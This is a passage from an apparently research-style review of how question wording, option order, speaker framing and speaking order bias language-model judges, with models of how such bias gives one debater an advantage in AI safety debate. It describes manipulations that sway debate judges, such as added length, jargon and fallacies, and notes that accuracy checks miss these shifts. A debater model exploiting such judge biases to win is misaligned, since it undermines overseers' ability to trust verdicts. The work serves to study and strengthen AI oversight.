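| GPT-4o | −1 point | −2 points |

On this measure, the two studies' results point the same way for all three models, even though their conclusions sound incompatible. Mistral and Gemma also lean towards yes in Braun's English data, by 20 and 28 points. The effects may be larger there because the models could not reason before answering, or because "Do you disagree that…?" is an awkward question. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to it 92% of the time.

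Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. GPT-4o's wording effect, calculated the same way, is close to zero in German but +32 points in Polish. Developers therefore can't infer the size or direction of the effect from human surveys, or even from tests of the same model in another language. They also can't assume that a question with two named options is neutral.

### Questions that suggest an answer

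In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on nine open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. Some questions named a possible answer without endorsing it, such as "Is it unsafe?", while others implied that the person asking already believed it, such as "The patch is unsafe, right?"

In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which part of the company to name in the claim. Lawyers had classified this as a question about courts. The researchers asked the models "Is this a courts question?", "This is a courts question, right?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", then repeated the questions with wrong categories such as consumer law.

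On multiple-choice questions, the models chose the correct category 55% to 62% of the time when the question named no category. Accuracy was 70% to 90% when the question named the correct category and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one.

On yes-or-no questions, the models were right only 52% to 61% of the time, while random guessing would score about 50%. No model answered every version of any case correctly, but that is a harsh standard because each case had at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases.

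Some of the questions were also ambiguous. A "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean "No, it isn't" or "No, that's wrong." The models had to answer without reasoning first, so a judge that can reason before answering may do better.

Kim and colleagues also compared leading questions with misleading reasons. Mistral 7B was right 28% of the time when a multiple-choice question named a wrong category, and 85% of the time when the question was neutral but came with a reason that favoured a wrong category. They conclude that the leading question causes most of the loss in accuracy. But all nine models did better with a misleading reason than with the neutral question alone, which suggests that the reasons also contained useful information. The comparison therefore doesn't fairly test whether a biased verdict question would do more harm than a bad argument.

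### "Should" and "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. Eight were commercial models from American companies, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1. Four came from Chinese developers, and four were small open models with one to four billion parameters. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The models were asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, worded either as "He should rob the store" or as "He should not rob the store".

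The small open models agreed with only about a quarter of the "should" proposals and a quarter of the "should not" proposals, a wording effect of −54 points. The effect was −8 points for the American commercial models and +16 for the Chinese ones, but it varied widely between dilemmas. The American models agreed 40% of the time that the repairman should rob the shop, but only 2% of the time that he should not. In the medical dilemmas, the commercial models as a group leaned towards agreement, accepting 41% of the "should" proposals and 93% of the "should not" proposals.

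Disagreeing with both proposals is not always a contradiction, since an action can be permissible without being required. Two people read the reasoning in 198 responses to check whether the models took this view, and found only one response that did. A more common problem was reasoning that contradicted the answer, which occurred in 13% of the responses overall and 32% of those from the small open models.

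The reasoning also varied less with the wording than the answers did. Readers classified it as supporting the action in 34% of cases under "should" and 26% under "should not". But a debate protocol normally counts only the final answer, so the defender still wins if a judge reasons in the objector's favor and then outputs the wrong word.

### Judging a claim and judging a speaker

Models often answer "Is the patch safe?" differently from "Is the defender right?", which is about a speaker, even though the same facts settle both questions. In a small early test, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tur (2026) found in *From Fact to Judgment* that GPT-4o-mini became more agreeable when it judged a speaker, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became too critical.

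*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) followed this by presenting more than 3,000 items from ten domains in two versions. In one, a model read a statement that a certain answer to a question was correct, and decided whether the statement was correct. In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the same answer, and the model decided whether Speaker 2 was correct.

They measure the difference by subtracting the change in accuracy on incorrect answers from the change in accuracy on correct ones. Suppose asking about the speaker instead of the statement raises a model's accuracy on correct answers from 60% to 75% and lowers its accuracy on incorrect answers from 80% to 65%. Average accuracy stays at 70%, but the score is 15 − (−15) = +30. A positive score means the model accepts more answers when a speaker gives them, and a negative score means it accepts fewer.

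Across five models, the average size of the score was 15.9 points, while accuracy changed by less than two points. The score adds two shifts together, so 15.9 points corresponds to a change of about eight points in how often a model accepts an answer. A developer who checked only the judge's accuracy would miss this change.

An earlier version of the study gives results for four of the models. Qwen 2.5 7B scored +33.8, Gemma 3 12B +29.5, GPT-4o-mini +9.0 and GPT-4o −1.1. GPT-4o's average was near zero because large shifts in opposite directions offset each other. It scored −53 on graduate-level science and +58 on Reddit posts about whether someone was overreacting in a personal conflict. If the science result carried over to technical debates, GPT-4o would be harder to convince that a speaker was right when the question asked about the speaker.

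Part of the shift may come from a difference in meaning. Saying that "digging" is *the correct answer* to what archaeologists spend most of their time doing is a stronger claim than giving it as an answer. GPT-4o-mini rejected the statement as overly simplistic but accepted the speaker's answer because digging is a primary activity, and a careful person might do the same. This difference in meaning wouldn't explain a case in which the model agreed that humans have 24 ribs but marked the speaker who said so as incorrect.

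The speaker's label matters too. With GPT-4o-mini, calling the second speaker "LLM" instead of "User" lowered the score by 17.7 points, while changing the speaker's name to suggest a different gender or ethnicity had little effect. Rabbani and colleagues suggest that models treat contradicting a human as worse than contradicting an AI. A judge might then be more sceptical if told that a debater is an AI than if told that the debater is a person.

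In a two-sided debate, a judge's general tendency to believe or doubt speakers may partly cancel out, because it applies to both debaters. This can't happen in consultancy, which has only one adviser. Kim and Khashabi report in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models readily gave in when a user challenged their answer in a follow-up message, but evaluated conflicting arguments well when they saw them together. That result concerns pressure from a user rather than the wording of a question, but it is some reason to expect a judge to do better when it sees both sides.

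Rabbani and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the shift in Qwen 2.5 7B, and all four helped on the nine benchmark domains. Telling the model to be honest lowered its score from +33.8 to +10.4 without improving accuracy. Fine-tuning it on examples with correct judgements lowered the score to +9.7 and raised accuracy from 59% to 81%. Both methods reduced the shift on average but over-corrected in three of the nine domains, making the model too sceptical of speakers. The fine-tuned model also agreed with everything in the Reddit conflicts, which were not in its training data.

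### Newer and larger models

Larger models are generally more consistent, but not always. Hwang and colleagues found that average inconsistency fell from 60% for Qwen 2.5 3B to 17% for the 7B model, rose to 26% for the 14B model because it was inconsistent on toxicity, and fell to 7% for the 72B model.

Newer models have improved less clearly. GPT-5 contradicted itself less often than GPT-4o on average, but slightly more often when judging prohibited help. Llama 3.3 70B was less consistent about truthfulness than Llama 3.1 70B, with a contradiction rate of 15.5% compared with 11.9%.

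Elkins and Chun rank models by how much their support for an action varies across four wordings, from 0 for no variation to 1 for a complete reversal. Two of the wordings change more than "should" to "should not", so the scores don't measure only the effect of negation. GPT-5.1 scored 0.18 and its successor GPT-5.2 scored 0.37, although the margins of error overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, close to the small open models. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20, and the version that doesn't scored 0.47. Reasoning therefore seems to help, but it doesn't remove the problem, since GPT-5 also reasoned before answering in the tests by Hwang and colleagues and was still affected by wording.

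More recent models can also react to wording in ways that people do not. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) had models simulate how participants in an experiment would change their opinions. The wording of the topic made no significant difference to how much real people changed their views. But when Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash simulated opinions on universal basic income, those opinions moved away from the statement participants had seen. This was not a judging task. The newest models in the judging studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are about a year old, and later models may be more consistent. Still, the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are a reason to test each new judge for consistency rather than assume it.

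## Separating the pull of the word, the position and the verdict

Suppose a judge answers no to both "Is it safe? Answer yes or no" and "Is it unsafe? Answer yes or no". The judge may favor the word "no", prefer whichever option comes last, or be reluctant to affirm any claim. All three explanations predict the same answers, because "yes" is both the first option and the affirmative verdict in each prompt. Flipping the question therefore shows that something other than the evidence influenced the judge, but it doesn't identify the cause.

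The remedy depends on the cause of the bias. Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" in half of the prompts cancels a preference for the last option, and replacing the words with letters removes a preference for the word "no". Neither change corrects a bias against affirming claims.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a bias that is ambiguous in this way. In its second study, with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, while people did not. Rewording the question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the bias also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas.

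The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. When a question asks whether to act, "no" means doing nothing, so a preference for inaction could also explain "no" answers. Braun attributed a similar lean toward "no" to the word itself, but testing that explanation requires prompts in which the word, the position and the verdict vary independently.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used such prompts. It covers 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, on subjects such as paying a ransom and assisted suicide. Each sets a moral rule against the option with the greater overall benefit. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with various reasoning settings, in 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials overall. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a vet, which several models refused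 to answer.

### Varying the question and the order

The first step uses four versions of each question. Huang asked models either whether they approved a course of action or whether they opposed it, changing only the verb, and told them to answer either "yes or no" or "no or yes".

To analyse a pair of opposite questions, pick one side of the dispute. Let p₊ be the probability that the judge takes that side when doing so means answering yes, and p₋ the probability when it means answering no. Then

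z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The first number, z, is the judge's stance, from −1 (always against that side) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, is the pull of whatever feature differs between the two questions.

Suppose a judge sides with "safe" 70% of the time when asked "Is it safe?" and 50% of the time when asked "Is it unsafe?" The *symmetrised verdict*, which combines the answers to both questions, is "safe" because z = 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2 is positive. The wording effect is b = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The judge's rates of answering yes to the two questions add up to 120%, and b is the excess over 100%. The values of z and b are equal here only by coincidence.

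Now suppose the judge saw "yes or no" in those prompts, and gives different answers when the prompt has "no or yes":

| Options in the prompt | Sides with "safe" when asked "Is it safe?" | Sides with "safe" when asked "Is it unsafe?" | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| no or yes | 62% | 58% | 0.04 |

A preference for "yes" and a preference for the first option push in the same direction in the first row and in opposite directions in the second. Averaging the two values of b therefore gives the pull of the word, (0.20 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.12. Half of their difference gives the *position effect*, (0.20 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.08. The stance is 0.2 in both rows, so the order of the options changed the size of the wording effect but not which side the judge favours overall.

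### Replacing the words with letters

The 0.12 could still reflect a preference for the word "yes", a preference for affirming the claim, or both, since a judge who answers "yes" does both. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with letters. Some prompts told the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and others reversed the meanings. The two verbs, two letter meanings and two orders give eight versions.

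*Verdict attachment* is the share of yes answers across all eight versions minus the share of no answers. Each letter means yes in half of the versions, and yes is listed first in half, so preferences for a letter or a position cancel. The judge's opinion cancels too, because a judge who consistently supports an action will answer yes when asked if they approve of it and no when asked if they oppose it. A judge who answers yes 71% of the time and no 29% has a verdict attachment of +0.42.

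Letters can introduce their own bias, so each letter must stand for each meaning equally often. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". In Huang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.40 towards the letter B. Huang therefore repeated the test with other labels, including numerals and plus and minus signs.

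### How a decided judge hides a bias

Even a judge who is easily swayed by wording will show little sign of it if every case is clear. Huang therefore needed to measure how strongly each model favoured one course of action without relying on a yes-or-no answer.

The models rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was. Huang varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable", then averaged the differences between the two courses' ratings to get θ, which runs from −1 to +1. Ratings also changed somewhat with the form of the question (the typical spread was 0.10 to 0.21), but they differed much more between dilemmas. A debate judge could similarly rate how likely the patch is to be safe and how likely it is to be unsafe.

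The probabilities of choosing a side are then modelled as

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The plus sign applies when the side is the "yes" answer, and the minus sign when it is the "no" answer. The susceptibility m is how far the wording pushes the judge, on the same scale as θ, and a smaller s means a more decisive judge.

With s = 0.25, the 70% and 50% in the patch example correspond to θ = 0.106 and m = 0.106. If the same judge sees a more clearly safe patch, with θ = 0.8, the probabilities become 97% and 94%. The wording effect falls from 20 points to 3, although the judge's susceptibility, m, is unchanged.

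Decisiveness has a similar effect. On a patch with θ = 0.4, this judge would show a gap of 12 points, while a judge with the same m but s = 0.05 would show a gap of less than one point. A small wording effect is therefore reassuring only if the test includes cases that the judge finds close.

Three configurations showed almost no wording effect, but this does not establish that they all resist it. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas. The fitted statistical model implies a substantial pull towards "no" that was hidden on the other 15 because its verdicts there were too clear. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data only loosely constrain its susceptibility. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 dilemmas and still showed almost no effect. Huang calls it genuinely robust, although the margin of error leaves room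 for a moderate susceptibility.

Huang tested the model by fitting it to Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and predicting the average pulls on ten new dilemmas. The model predicted −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for position, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. But it predicted individual dilemmas poorly, and for position, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate. The model explains well why a bias doesn't show in clear cases, but there is little evidence that it can predict one.

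### Two kinds of yes-no bias

The table gives results for six configurations. Negative numbers in the first two columns mean a lean towards "no", and negative numbers in the position column mean a lean towards the last option. The wording effect comes from prompts with "yes" first, so it equals the sum of the word and position effects, apart from rounding.

| Model and reasoning setting | Wording effect, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment, letters |
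|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, none | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, none | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything. Its −0.91 means its shares of yes answers to "approve" and "oppose" added up to only 9% instead of 100%. When letters replaced the words, its verdict attachment was close to zero, so it was not generally reluctant to affirm claims. The exact split is less certain than the overall pattern, because Sonnet 4.5 often gave no usable answer and fewer than half of its sets of four matched prompts were complete.

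The −0.21 for position means that Sonnet 4.5 also favoured the option at the end of the prompt. With "no or yes", its wording effect would be −0.70 + 0.21, or about −0.49, so an auditor who tried only one order could get a very different estimate. Position effects vary widely between models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the order of the options mostly made little difference, except for GPT-5-mini, whose yes-no answers shifted by up to 23.3 points.

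GPT-5.6-Luna shows the opposite pattern from Sonnet 4.5. Its wording effect was close to zero. Clear-cut dilemmas can't explain this, because 16 of the 18 were close to a tie. When it answered with letters, it strongly favoured affirming the claim, whichever letter meant yes. Its verdict attachment was still +0.38 with numerals and +0.39 with plus and minus signs, so the letters did not cause this preference.

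An ordinary flipped-question check can't detect a verdict attachment, because "yes" always means affirming the claim. If a model leans toward affirming but away from the word "yes", the two biases offset each other in every prompt. Reversing the order of the options doesn't help, because each word still stands for the same verdict. If the effects add up, Luna's verdict attachment of +0.42 and its word effect of −0.03 imply a pull of about −0.45 from the words themselves.

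Other tests cast doubt on this account. When Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, Luna showed almost no bias towards either, and when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", it leaned towards "I do". Neither result suggests a strong bias against affirmative words. Luna may favour the affirmative mainly when it has to translate its verdict into a code. If so, its answers to the plain question did not contain a hidden bias of that size.

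The attachment also depended on how Huang reversed the question. Besides swapping "approve" and "oppose", Huang rewrote the whole question so that yes favoured the other course of action. For the patch, the two questions might be "Should the company install it?" and "Should the company hold it back?" With this rewriting, Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the margin of error on the lower figure includes zero. Its ordinary wording effect grew from −0.08 to −0.35, which a flipped-question check would easily have caught. Sonnet 4.5's wording effect barely changed, from −0.91 to −0.96.

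Sonnet 4.5's bias is therefore much better established than Luna's. The Luna result does show that a model can pass a flipped-question check and still give inconsistent verdicts when the answer format changes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, which Huang called robust, is another example. It had almost no wording effect with "yes" and "no" but a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters.

### What reasoning changes

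Reasoning greatly reduced the largest effects. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's wording effect shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, however, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect but left the pull towards "no" about as strong as before. GPT-5.4-mini's wording effect was near zero without reasoning, +0.19 with low effort and +0.11 with high effort.

The ordinary check would have missed Luna's improvement. Luna's wording effect stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 with low effort and +0.22 with high effort.

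Enabling reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. Sonnet 5 at low effort produced no reasoning on 99% of calls. A model's biases can also change while its name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, a measure of Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option roughly halved, while its lean towards "no" did not change. This comparison used only a small set of matched prompts.

### Letting the judge answer in its own words

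Another way to avoid the pull of "yes", "no", A and B is to have models answer without them. Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do. Two other models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, then read each answer and recorded which course the answering model had chosen, or that it had chosen neither.

The two readers recorded the same choice for 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They never recorded opposite choices and disagreed only about whether an answer had made a choice. Changing the order or the labels of the options shown to the readers reversed none of their decisions. Huang also checked 120 deliberately difficult answers by hand and disagreed with a reader only once about which option an answer had chosen. Huang agreed with the readers less often about whether an answer had made a choice, matching the Claude reader 88% of the time and the GPT reader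 78%.

These figures show that the readers reliably worked out what each answer meant, but not that the answers were unbiased. For evidence on bias, Huang compared each model's choices with its graded ratings across the dilemmas and found a typical correlation of 0.87. The correlation with the stance z from the yes-no questions was the same.

A high correlation means that a model ranked the dilemmas in roughly the same way under both methods. It can stay high even if one method shifts every answer towards the same side, and such a shift would give one debater an advantage. Free text removes the labels, but Huang's results don't rule out a bias from the question itself.

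### Newer models and other question forms

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) extended the approach to eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with 1.1 million replies in six languages. The models judged whether people in short stories had acted wrongly. When asked a plain yes-no question, every model leaned towards "no" in every language, including Claude Sonnet 5, which had leaned slightly towards "yes" in the earlier dilemmas. The average wording effect was −0.22 on the scale used here. The paper reports it as −0.11 because Huang and colleagues halve the difference between the two wordings.

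Huang and colleagues also had the models choose between letters that stood for complete statements. For the patch, A might mean "The patch is safe" and B "The patch is unsafe". This choice doesn't require a "yes" or "no", but the models still favoured the statement containing the word used in the question. A judge with this bias would lean towards "The patch is safe" after "Is it safe?" and towards "The patch is unsafe" after "Is it unsafe?" Reversing the order of the statements would not correct the bias, because the question would still contain the same word.

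Huang and colleagues also measured how often the ambiguity of negative questions leads to misreadings. After a question such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", 31% of replies began with a yes or no that, under the researchers' scoring rule, contradicted the rest of the sentence, compared with 3% after plain questions. Anyone who asked a judge "Isn't the patch safe?" and recorded only the first word would often misread the verdict, even if the full reply was clear.

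### From moral dilemmas to debates

All of these results come from models judging moral dilemmas without debaters. The dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so the experiments can show that a model's verdicts are inconsistent but not which verdict is wrong. A debate might settle the question firmly enough to hide a bias, or leave the judge undecided and so more susceptible to one.

A model can also be neutral, neither approving nor opposing, so answering no to both questions may be honest. Huang argues that neutrality is not the main explanation, partly because the models nearly always took a side in free text. But at least one free-text prompt told them they had to decide, so a neutral model could still have named a course of action. In the patch example, the definitions of "safe" and "unsafe" rule out a neutral position, which makes two noes harder to justify. A judge could still be unsure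 which word applies, and the model of p₊ and p₋ predicts that wording will matter most in those cases.

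## How a wording effect becomes an advantage for one debater

A judge who leans towards "yes" helps the debater arguing for that answer. The size of the advantage depends on how clearly the arguments favour the right answer, and a simple model of the judge gives an estimate.

### A threshold for saying yes

Suppose the judge combines the arguments into a single score for how strongly they support "yes", and says yes if the score is above a threshold. The score is noisy because the judge overlooks some points and overrates others, so the side with the better case usually wins, but not always. A wording that makes the judge readier to say yes lowers the threshold, and one that makes the judge more reluctant raises it.

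The model is easiest to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A side that wins 73% of the time has odds of 2.7 to 1, so its log-odds are 1. Let d be the log-odds that the correct side wins before a neutral judge, and let δ be the distance that the wording pushes the judge towards "yes". The correct side then wins with probability

σ(d + δ) if it needs a yes, and σ(d − δ) if it needs a no,

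where σ again converts log-odds into a probability. Huang's formula for the moral dilemmas has the same form, with d = θ/s and δ = m/s.

Suppose d = 1, δ = 0.4 and the question is "Is it safe?" When the patch is safe, the defender needs a yes and wins 80% of the time. When the patch is unsafe and the evidence is just as strong, the objector needs a no and wins only 65% of the time. Each would win 73% of the time before a neutral judge. The defender therefore has a side advantage of about 16 percentage points, and switching to "Is it unsafe?" would give the objector the same advantage.

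A shift of 0.4 is large but not extreme. The ten-point gap in the surveys that Krosnick reviewed corresponds to a δ of about 0.2, which would give the defender an advantage of 8 points instead of 16. The judge in the earlier example has a wording effect of 20 points, or a δ of 0.42.

### Why accuracy hides the advantage

If half of the patches are safe, the judge in this example is right 72.4% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a neutral judge. The bias toward the defender adds correct verdicts on safe patches and incorrect ones on unsafe patches, and these nearly cancel in the average. In an experiment with 400 debates, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about two points in either direction, so nobody would notice a loss of 0.7 points.

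For small shifts, with p = σ(d),

side advantage ≈ 2δp(1 − p) and loss of accuracy ≈ ½δ²p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The advantage grows in proportion to δ, but the loss of accuracy grows with the square of δ. Halving δ from 0.4 to 0.2 halves the advantage and reduces the loss of accuracy to 0.2 points. Even when δ is 0.8, which gives the defender an advantage of 31 points, accuracy falls by less than three points.

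A biased question can even raise accuracy. If 80% of the company's patches are safe, the judge is right 77% of the time when asked "Is it safe?" and 68% of the time when asked "Is it unsafe?" A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the first. A judge who knew that 80% of the patches were safe should lean towards "safe", starting from log-odds of 1.39. But the lean in this example comes from the wording and would be there even if most patches were unsafe. A judge asked "Is it safe?" also lets through 35% of the unsafe patches, compared with 27% for a neutral judge.

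Psychologists separate the two quantities with signal detection theory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding whether to act, gives the usual formulas. If H is the share of safe patches that the judge calls safe, F is the share of unsafe patches that the judge calls safe, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

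Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge tells safe patches from unsafe ones. The criterion, c, measures where the judge sets the threshold, and a negative value means the judge calls patches safe too readily. In the patch example, the wording barely changes d′, from 1.23 to 1.22, but moves c from 0 to −0.24. Under "Is it unsafe?", c is +0.24.

Real prompts roughly follow this pattern. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether an AI had written a text. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, more than the 0.48 that separates the two patch questions, and moved d′ by 0.16. Adding a sentence about how common AI texts were moved the criterion by 0.42 and d′ by 0.13. The separation between criterion and d′ is therefore imperfect, and it will fail for some wordings. For example, a judge who misreads "not safe" gets worse at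 telling the two kinds of patch apart, which a change in threshold can't represent.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion also helps separate the ways an argument can affect a judge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to AI overseers who accept or reject a recommendation after reading an account of how another system reached it. A long, rigorous-looking account might lower sensitivity by making flaws harder to catch. Or it might shift the criterion by giving the overseer more to doubt, which would lead to more rejections of both sound and flawed work.

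### Close cases

As in Huang's model of the dilemmas, wording matters most in close cases. With δ fixed at 0.4, the threshold model gives:

| Log-odds for the correct side, d | Wins before a neutral judge | Wins if it needs "yes" | Wins if it needs "no" | Side advantage | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 40.1% | 20 points | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 71.1% | 52.5% | 19 points | 0.4 points |
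| 1 | 73.1% | 80.2% | 64.6% | 16 points | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 91.7% | 83.2% | 8 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 93.1% | 4 points | 0.3 points |

Question wording gives a debater the greatest advantage when the judge can't tell who is right. In that case it doesn't lower the judge's accuracy, because a judge who is guessing is right half of the time, whichever debater the guesses favor.

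Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far AI judges follow the better advocate in legal disputes. They expected a competent judge to answer an easy question correctly whatever the advocates said, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one human judge had dissented, the kind of close case debate is meant for.

### When only one answer is on trial

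In consultancy and proposer-critic debate, a judge who tends to say yes will accept too many answers. Elasky and colleagues found over-acceptance in consultancy and measured the effect of adding a critic.

The experiment kept the proposer's answers fixed and varied who spoke about them. The critic helped with three of the five model pairs: one pair on programming problems, and the Gemini and Claude Opus pairs on logic puzzles. In those three, the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as they did without it. If the critic had only made the judges more suspicious, they would also have rejected more right answers, so it must have given them usable information, such as an input on which the program fails.

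When the judges saw an answer without any argument for it, Qwen and Gemini accepted too many answers and Opus 4.5 accepted too few. When the Qwen judge also saw the critic's opening statement, its acceptance rate fell by 35 percentage points for wrong answers and rose by about two points for right ones. Opus 4.5's acceptance rate rose by 33 points for right answers but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones, so it seems to have become more willing to accept answers in general as well as better at telling right from wrong.

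It isn't clear how much of the over-acceptance was due to wording. A judge who has heard only a confident defence of an answer has some reason to accept it, and a weak judge may be unable to check it. The word "correct" could add to the effect, but Elasky and colleagues asked for the same verdict throughout. Asking half of the judges whether the solution contains an error would have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of hearing only one side.

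In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who learn a model's answer before they reach a verdict. They gave 192 participants four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each of two answers, talked to the model, and then gave new probabilities. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

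After the conversation, participants had moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. These figures can be split in the same way as the patch verdicts. Half their sum, 1.16, is how far participants leaned towards the model whether or not it was right. Half their difference, 0.36, is how much they learned about whether the answer was right, and it is about a third the size of the lean.

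But the participants' lean towards the model's answer may have been reasonable. Someone who knows only that a model with 75% accuracy has answered a question should move towards that answer by ln 3, or 1.10, in log-odds, which is almost exactly what these participants did. A lean produced by wording never has that justification. However, following the model left the participants with little to contribute. After the conversation they were right 71% of the time, less often than the model on its own.

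Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation. These participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 log-odds on average, compared with 1.60 for the others. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, and their probabilities had somewhat worse Brier scores, a standard measure of forecast error. Recchia and colleagues varied whether people saw both arguments but kept the question the same.

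### Presentation and speaking order

When the judge chooses between two named answers, neither debater needs the judge to say "yes", but other features of the debate can still shift the threshold. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured one such shift with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

Liu and colleagues took four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, with three speeches each. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies, or repeatedly tying them back to information the judge had seen early on. The facts of the story stayed the same. Each story had one unaltered debate and two versions of each manipulation for each side, for a total of 68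 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the guilty suspect, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues measure this shift from the midpoint, so switching the manipulation from one side to the other moves verdicts by about 17 points. That corresponds to a δ of roughly 0.35 in the threshold model, close to the 0.4 in the patch example. The estimated effects of the four manipulations were similar, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm any of them separately.

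Two features of the design affect how well the number generalizes. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so they had selected arguments that could sway a judge. They also rewrote one side's speeches without changing the other side's, so the opponent never got to answer the new version, whereas a real opponent could have told the judge to ignore the jargon.

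There is a hint that this would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants answered the questions about manipulation after giving their verdicts, and people may be quicker to see tricks in a case they have just rejected.

Speaking order had a larger effect than any of the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the threshold model, speaking first added about 0.45 log-odds and being right added less than 0.1. This would count strongly against debate, but the result comes from four stories, and within each story the same suspect's accuser always spoke first. If the culprit was easier to spot in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, differences between the stories could explain part of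 the gap.

Other judges have leaned the opposite way. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. In one format, both debaters wrote at the same time. In the other, they took turns, so the second could reply to the first within each round and had the last word. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate by naming one of two stances.

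When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the match-ups, by margins far too large for chance, even though the first speaker had picked which stance to defend. Some of the advantage may be deserved, because the second speaker can rebut arguments that the first has no chance to repair, and even a perfect judge would give credit for that. Since the questions have no correct answer, the experiment can't distinguish a better case from a bias towards the last speaker, or measure a side advantage.

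In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 and climate change, speaking order affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than those of a small Qwen model. The direction and size of an order effect therefore have to be measured for each judge and format, as does the preference for "yes" or "no".

### Naming the winner or the loser

All of these studies changed the debate itself, by varying who spoke, in what order, or in what style. To measure the effect of the verdict question, researchers would have to keep the transcripts fixed and change only the question. No published study appears to have done this with opposite yes-or-no questions about debates between AI systems.

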